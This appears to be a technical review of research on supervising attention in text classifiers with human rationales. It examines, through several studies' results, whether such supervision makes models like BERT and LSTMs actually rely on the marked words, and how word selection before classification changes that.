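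The researchers supervised one head in BERT's eighth layer. Annotators had marked about 94 per cent of the tokens it then highlighted. Its overlap with the annotators' rationales, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention. Yet comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the attended words affects the prediction, was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. The researchers infer that the model also uses the wider context.

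The contrast was larger in Portuguese, where comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the supervised model's attention and 0.909 for LIME on the same type of encoder without supervision. The baselines in both languages come from earlier papers that trained their models separately, so small differences mean little. Comprehensiveness also compares different words in different models. It tests whether attention identifies the words that matter most, not whether supervision made the marked words matter more.

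### Four models and fourteen tasks

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens compared more tasks and architectures in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They supervised the last layer's attention in BERT, ModernBERT and two small decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo. The four models have 110 to 160 million parameters. The 14 task versions included sentiment, hate speech, recognising arguments, and detecting names or particular types of phrase. They trained each combination with three seeds.

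| Model | Tasks where average F1 improved | Of these, improvements consistent across resampled runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

The consistency check, which repeatedly resampled the three runs, gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. BERT's largest gain was 14 per cent, from a baseline F1 of 0.692, when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data. On the same task, F1 fell by 7 per cent for Pythia and 3 per cent for ModernBERT. ModernBERT gained 22 per cent on one version of the hate speech data, but from a baseline of only 0.499, so even with supervision it stayed below unsupervised BERT's 0.660.

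These F1 scores are weak evidence of whether the model relies on the marked words. A model can improve because an extra loss reduces overfitting, and the study has no control with random tokens to rule this out. A lack of improvement is equally ambiguous, because the model may already have used the marked words, or supervision may have made it stop using a shortcut that also works on the test set.

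The study also measures sufficiency, which has more bearing on reliance. Sufficiency is the probability the model gives the correct label on the full text minus the probability it gives that label when only the rationale remains. If the correct label gets 0.9 on "great film !" and 0.6 on "great" alone, sufficiency is 0.3. A model that comes to rely mainly on the marked words should have a sufficiency closer to zero. Supervision did not have this effect in BERT and Pythia. Across datasets, the averages were further from zero, more variable, or both.

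This is only weak evidence against a general shift towards the marked words, because a list of isolated words is an unusual input. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out within a dataset. More importantly, sufficiency doesn't test what happens when the rationale and the rest of the text support different labels. Supervised BERT might classify a review correctly from its rationale alone and still follow the punctuation in the full text, as it did in the experiment with the reversed cue.

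## Conditions under which supervised attention does constrain the model

Attention supervision has worked better in a small recurrent network than in BERT. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a classifier's attention on human rationales. On one of their two datasets, the attention was then highest on the word that mattered most to the prediction.

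### A recurrent network whose attention became faithful

The classifier predicts how one entity in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the word "hurt" links "Socialized medicine" to "Medicare". The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer, and the final classifier receives only the weighted sum of the LSTM's vectors. The attention loss is the KL divergence from a target that spreads the weight evenly over the marked words.

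The GFBF corpus records whether something is good or bad for something else, and its rationales, the words annotators marked, average fewer than two words. The MPQA corpus records attitudes, and its rationales average more than four words. For pairs of entities known to be related, supervising attention raised accuracy from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent on GFBF and from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent on MPQA. Zhong and colleagues also trained a model to predict the marked words as a separate task, using the same annotations without constraining the attention weights. That model reached only 85.1 per cent on GFBF and 63.0 per cent on MPQA, so part of the gain probably came from changing the attention weights.

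To test faithfulness, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and found the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then ranked the words by attention weight and counted how many they had to check to reach that word. They also added up the weight on the words ranked above it, a total that would be about 0.5 if the order were random.

| Corpus and supervision | Words to check | Weight on higher-ranked words |
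|---|---|---|
| GFBF, none | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, 100 rationales | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| GFBF, all rationales | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, all rationales | 16.98 | 0.69 |

The GFBF figures are for correct predictions, but attention also improved on wrong ones, from 8.71 words to 2.68. On this corpus, supervised attention was a good guide to the most influential word, and 100 rationales were nearly enough for that.

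This doesn't show that the model came to rely more on the marked words, because the attention may have moved to words the model was already using. Before supervision, it took 8.46 checks to reach the most influential word and 8.00 to reach a marked word, which would make sense if these were often the same word.

The example sentence shows how this could happen. The model replaces both entities with learned placeholders, so the vector at "Medicare" starts with no information about that word. Any evidence about the relation that the unsupervised model got by attending to "Medicare" must therefore have come from other words, such as "hurt", through the recurrent encoder. Moving the attention weight to "hurt" would make the attention faithful even if the model kept using the same word as before.

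Supervision lowered the error rate on GFBF from 19.6 to 11.3 per cent, so it did change the model's predictions. Some of that improvement may well come from greater reliance on the marked words. But Zhong and colleagues don't report whether the most influential word was more often a marked one after supervision, and they had no control with random tokens.

On MPQA, finding the most influential word by checking words in order of supervised attention took an average of 17 checks, more than checking them in random order. People recruited online still preferred supervised attention in 34.7 per cent of comparisons and unsupervised attention in 18.0 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer rationales contain redundant words, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This can't be the whole explanation, because if the attention had matched a rationale of four or five words and the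 model had relied on one of them, four or five checks would have been enough. The higher average suggests that the model often relied on words outside the rationale, or that its attention often missed the rationale in new sentences.

### Encoder or test?

The same encoder gave opposite results on the two corpora, so using a shallow recurrent network is not enough to make supervised attention faithful. The network does remove one obstacle, because it has no residual connection that bypasses the attention layer.

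Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTM encoders with one, three and five layers on hate speech, restaurant reviews and natural language inference. With more layers, attention matched human rationales less closely, whether they supervised it with annotations or with heuristics such as word lists, or only encouraged it to concentrate on few words. They suggest that deeper encoders suppress the information an attention layer needs to tell words apart.

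Attention in deep transformers can be trained to match the rationale, though depth may make this harder. Ferreira et al. and Herrewijnen et al. both raised the plausibility AUC of a transformer's last-layer attention above 80. These results contradict Nguyen et al., who infer that attention in deep transformers is unlikely to be plausible and mention discouraging preliminary attempts with BERT-type models. Nguyen et al. measured only plausibility, so their results don't show whether depth weakens the effect of supervision on reliance.

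The difference in tests probably matters at least as much as the difference in encoders. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether attributions other than attention moved towards the rationale, while Zhong and colleagues tested whether attention agreed with the most influential word. A model that had relied on the marked words all along could do well on Zhong's test without showing any change on Ferreira's. Replacing one word at a time also misses repeated cues. If every sentence in a review ends in "!", the model may lose little confidence when one exclamation mark is replaced.

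### Matching remedies to routes

The table shows how several changes to the model or its training affect the three routes by which evidence from unmarked words can influence a prediction.

| Change | Mixing into marked positions | Bypassing the weights | Large vectors with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply attention to separate word vectors | blocked | blocked if the classifier reads only the weighted sum | open |
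| Keep each hidden state close to its word vector | reduced | unchanged | reduced |
| Scale attention by a score for each word | open | unchanged | open, with an extra free factor |
| Supervise attention rollout across all layers | reduced | reduced | open |
| Delete unselected words before classification | blocked | blocked | blocked |

When the value vectors are fixed, different attention weights can produce the same output. This non-identifiability needs no separate remedy, because shifting between such weights also changes how much the model relies on each word.

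### Attention over separate word vectors

The simplest way to prevent mixing is to compute each vector from one word alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic network, in which they froze attention weights from other models, works like this. Let v_i be the vector for word i, α_i its attention weight and θ the direction in which the classifier reads the result. Leaving out a constant, the score is

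Σ_i α_i (θ · v_i).

Each word contributes only its own term to the score. Suppose the attention weights on all unmarked words add up to ε, and the absolute value of θ · v_i never exceeds M. Unmarked words can then change the score by at most εM. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 if M is 2 and 1.0 if M is 20.

Attention supervision reduces ε but doesn't limit M. If the lengths of v_i and θ were also capped, a low attention loss would limit what unmarked words can contribute. Unmarked words could still affect the weights of marked ones through the softmax, but the effect is small if each word's attention score depends only on that word. For example, if marked words hold 0.95 of the attention, deleting all the unmarked words would multiply the remaining weights by 1 / 0.95, an increase of about 5 per cent.

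*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compares encoders with and without mixing, though without supervising attention with rationales. The researchers placed the same kinds of attention layer on five encoders and deleted words in order of attention weight until the decision changed. On average they had to delete 41 per cent of the words with an encoder that processes each word separately, 56 per cent with an LSTM and 59 per cent with BERT. This suggests that attention is a better guide to the important words without mixing, but BERT's decisions may simply have been harder to change, since BERT also needed more deletions than the word-by-word encoder when the researchers used a better ranking (52 per cent against 17).

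An encoder without context can be much less accurate than BERT. On SST, the encoder without context had an F1 score of 0.76 and BERT about 0.91. On IMDb, the scores were 0.88 and 0.93. An LSTM did about as well as the encoder without context on both datasets, so most of the gap reflects what BERT gains from pre-training and from its deeper use of context, which a model loses when it keeps words separate.

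### Keeping hidden states close to their words

A less drastic option is to keep the recurrent encoder but penalise it for moving too far from the original words. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, did this with a bidirectional LSTM and one attention layer. Let e_t be the input vector of word t, h_t the encoder's vector at that position and T the number of words. Their tying loss is

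L_tying = (δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²,

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero if the encoder copies every word without adding any context.

After training, they either shuffled the attention weights or made them all equal. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for one of their two attention mechanisms, and the drops in F1 in percentage points.

| Dataset and training | F1 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
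|---|---|---|---|
| SST, ordinary | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| SST, tying | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDb, ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| IMDb, tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on where the attention fell. It lowered F1 by at most 1.7 points across five datasets and both attention mechanisms.

Tutek and Šnajder also looked at what the classifier would predict if a single position had all the attention weight. In an ordinary model trained on news articles, a single position gave the correct label a probability of 0.887 on average. Nearly every vector must therefore have held strong evidence for the label, including those at neutral words. With tying, the average was 0.615, much closer to the 0.5 expected from a vector with no evidence. This directly supports the idea that mixing makes attention weights unimportant and that training can reduce the mixing.

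Even with the penalty, the vector at one word can carry a cue from elsewhere in the text. Suppose the LSTM adds 0.1 to one entry of the vector at "great" when the text contains "!", and subtracts 0.1 when it contains "?". The squared distance is only 0.01, but a classifier that multiplies this entry by 30 turns the change into +3 or −3. As with attention over separate word vectors, limiting the classifier's weights would make the penalty more effective.

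The experiments also measure sensitivity to changed weights, not reliance on the attended words. In the earlier network, where "great" collects the punctuation cue and [CLS] attends to "great", moving the weight to "film" would lower the score from 0.99 to about 0.01. The output depends strongly on the weights even though the word "great" does not affect it. Tutek and Šnajder did not train attention on rationales either, and they recommend further tests on datasets that include rationales.

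Their other main method trains the encoder to predict hidden words from the words around them, as in BERT's pre-training. It also made predictions more sensitive to the weights in many cases, but it is less promising for limiting mixing because predicting a hidden word requires context, whereas the tying loss penalises added context.

Depth may weaken the effect of tying. In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, equal attention weights lowered the tied model's score by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer, 51.2 with two and 7.6 with three. The pattern was less regular on other datasets, and a penalty designed for a one-layer LSTM can't be expected to work unchanged in a 12-layer transformer.

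### Scaling attention and supervising whole-network scores

Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the encoder as it was and gave each word in the vocabulary an additional score that doesn't depend on context. If s_i is the score for the word at position i, the classifier receives

c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i.

The method was expected to reduce the effect of mixing. Its linear version considerably improved rankings based on attention weight multiplied by its gradient. For the LSTM, deleting the top-ranked word changed the decision in 12.8 per cent of texts, up from 8.3. But when words were ranked by raw attention weight, the LSTM's figure fell from 6.2 to 4.8 per cent, and the figure also fell for three of the other four encoders, all except BERT.

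The formula suggests why. Increasing α_i by a small amount changes the classifier's score in proportion to s_i (θ · h_i), so the gradient includes the new factor s_i, which is missing from the raw weight. Part of the information about a word's importance has moved from α_i to s_i.

An attention supervision loss on α_i alone could be very low while a large s_i makes up for the small weight on "!". To prevent this, the loss would have to cover the product α_i s_i, but even then the vector at "great" could contain information about "!".

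The extra scores lowered accuracy only slightly in most models. The clearest exception was BERT on SST, where F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.85 with a version that weights each entry of the word vector separately.

Supervising a score for the whole network also influences what the lower layers learn, as seen in the constrained rollout models of Ferreira and colleagues. But this supervision made those models less accurate, and it does not constrain the value vectors.

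### Selecting words before classification

A stronger design removes words from the input instead of reducing their weight. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) do this with FRESH, the method they present in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train a BERT-type model on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the words. A selector then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. They train a separate classifier that receives only the selected words, both in training and at test time.

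The scores used to select tokens need not be faithful to the model that produced them. Even if the attention weight on "great" reflects information from "!", the final classifier receives only the word "great" and computes new vectors from it. Information from the deleted "!" therefore cannot reach this classifier through mixing, a residual connection or a small attention weight.

The table shows the loss in F1. One column gives results when the selector always kept the words with the highest attention weights, and the last column gives the best result from four FRESH variants for each dataset.

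| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Highest attention weights | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

(Evidence Inference asks what a clinical trial found, and MultiRC asks whether an answer about a passage is correct.) The last column is slightly optimistic because it shows the variant with the best test score. The loss in performance was largest on SST, where the average text has 17 words and the classifier saw only three or four of them, and smallest on film reviews, which average 728 words. Such reviews contain a lot of redundant evidence. People who read random continuous passages making up about 30 per cent of a review still labelled 84 per cent of reviews correctly.

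Human rationales can supervise the selector in this design. Jain and colleagues mixed them with the automatic targets, which improved performance slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. A selector that learns to keep only marked words prevents the classifier from reading the others, which ordinary attention supervision does not do.

### Why selection after encoding is too late

It matters whether tokens are removed before or after encoding. In the network that stores the punctuation cue at "great", a selector that zeroes every vector except the one at "great" still passes the cue to the classifier. Deleting "!" before layer 1 prevents this.

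Chalkidis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained a classifier with this weakness on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicants accuse a state of violating, and it selects about 30 per cent of the paragraphs as its reasons. BERT encodes each paragraph separately, then two transformer layers mix information between paragraphs. The model sets the vectors of unselected paragraphs to zero only after this mixing. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed vectors "probably have some information leak".

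The results give a rough idea of how much information from the masked paragraphs affected the model's performance. The basic version of the model had an F1 score of 73.1 when it encoded whole cases and then masked the paragraphs it had not selected. When the input contained only the selected paragraphs, F1 fell to 69.5. If the selected vectors had held nothing from other paragraphs and the selection had stayed the same, removing those paragraphs would not have changed the score.

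Leakage could explain the drop, but the model may also have selected different paragraphs from the shortened input, or performed worse on incomplete cases because it was trained on complete ones. The unselected paragraphs did contain evidence that could have leaked. With only those paragraphs as input, the model still reached 58.8, compared with 30.8 for a random classifier.

Supervising the selection didn't solve the problem. When Chalkidis and colleagues trained the mask to match the paragraphs that the court cites in its decisions, F1 was again 73.1 on whole cases, and it fell to 69.2 on the selected paragraphs. Applying the mask before the two mixing layers would work better, because BERT encodes each paragraph separately up to that point. Deleting a paragraph's vector there would remove all its information from the input to those layers.

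### What the selector can still pass on

With input removal, the classifier g receives only S(x), the words selected from text x, so its prediction g(S(x)) is guaranteed to stay the same as long as S(x) does. But the selector takes the whole text as input, so changing an unselected word can alter which words are selected.

Suppose a selector keeps "great" from "great film !" and "film" from "great film ?". A classifier that sees only the selected word can learn to predict "positive" from "great" and "negative" from "film", so the punctuation determines every prediction even though the classifier never sees it. FRESH trains its selector and classifier separately, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of word. But the selector's scores still come from a model trained to predict the label, and they can depend on what that model predicts.

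Human rationales don't necessarily prevent this. In a review that says "great acting, awful plot", annotators who mark only reasons for the label will mark "great" if the review is positive and "awful" if it is negative. To predict their marks, a selector has to predict the label. If the training reviews contain planted punctuation, the easiest way to do so is to keep "great" when the review ends in "!" and "awful" when it ends in "?". The explanation would look convincing, and the classifier would rely only on the word it shows, but the selector would have chosen that word based on the punctuation.

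Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why the selector chose a particular passage or how the classifier uses it. If the selection includes both "great" and "!", the classifier may rely on either. Reversing a planted cue, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did with supervised attention, would reveal dependence on that cue in either component if the test covered the selector and classifier together.

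To prevent unselected text from influencing the selection, the selector would have to assess each unit without access to the others. This is feasible for court cases, because a paragraph alone is often enough to show whether it supports an allegation. Changing a rejected paragraph would then not affect the prediction as long as the selector still rejected it. The restriction is much more severe for single words, since the selector would have to determine whether to keep "great" without access to the word before it, which might be "not".
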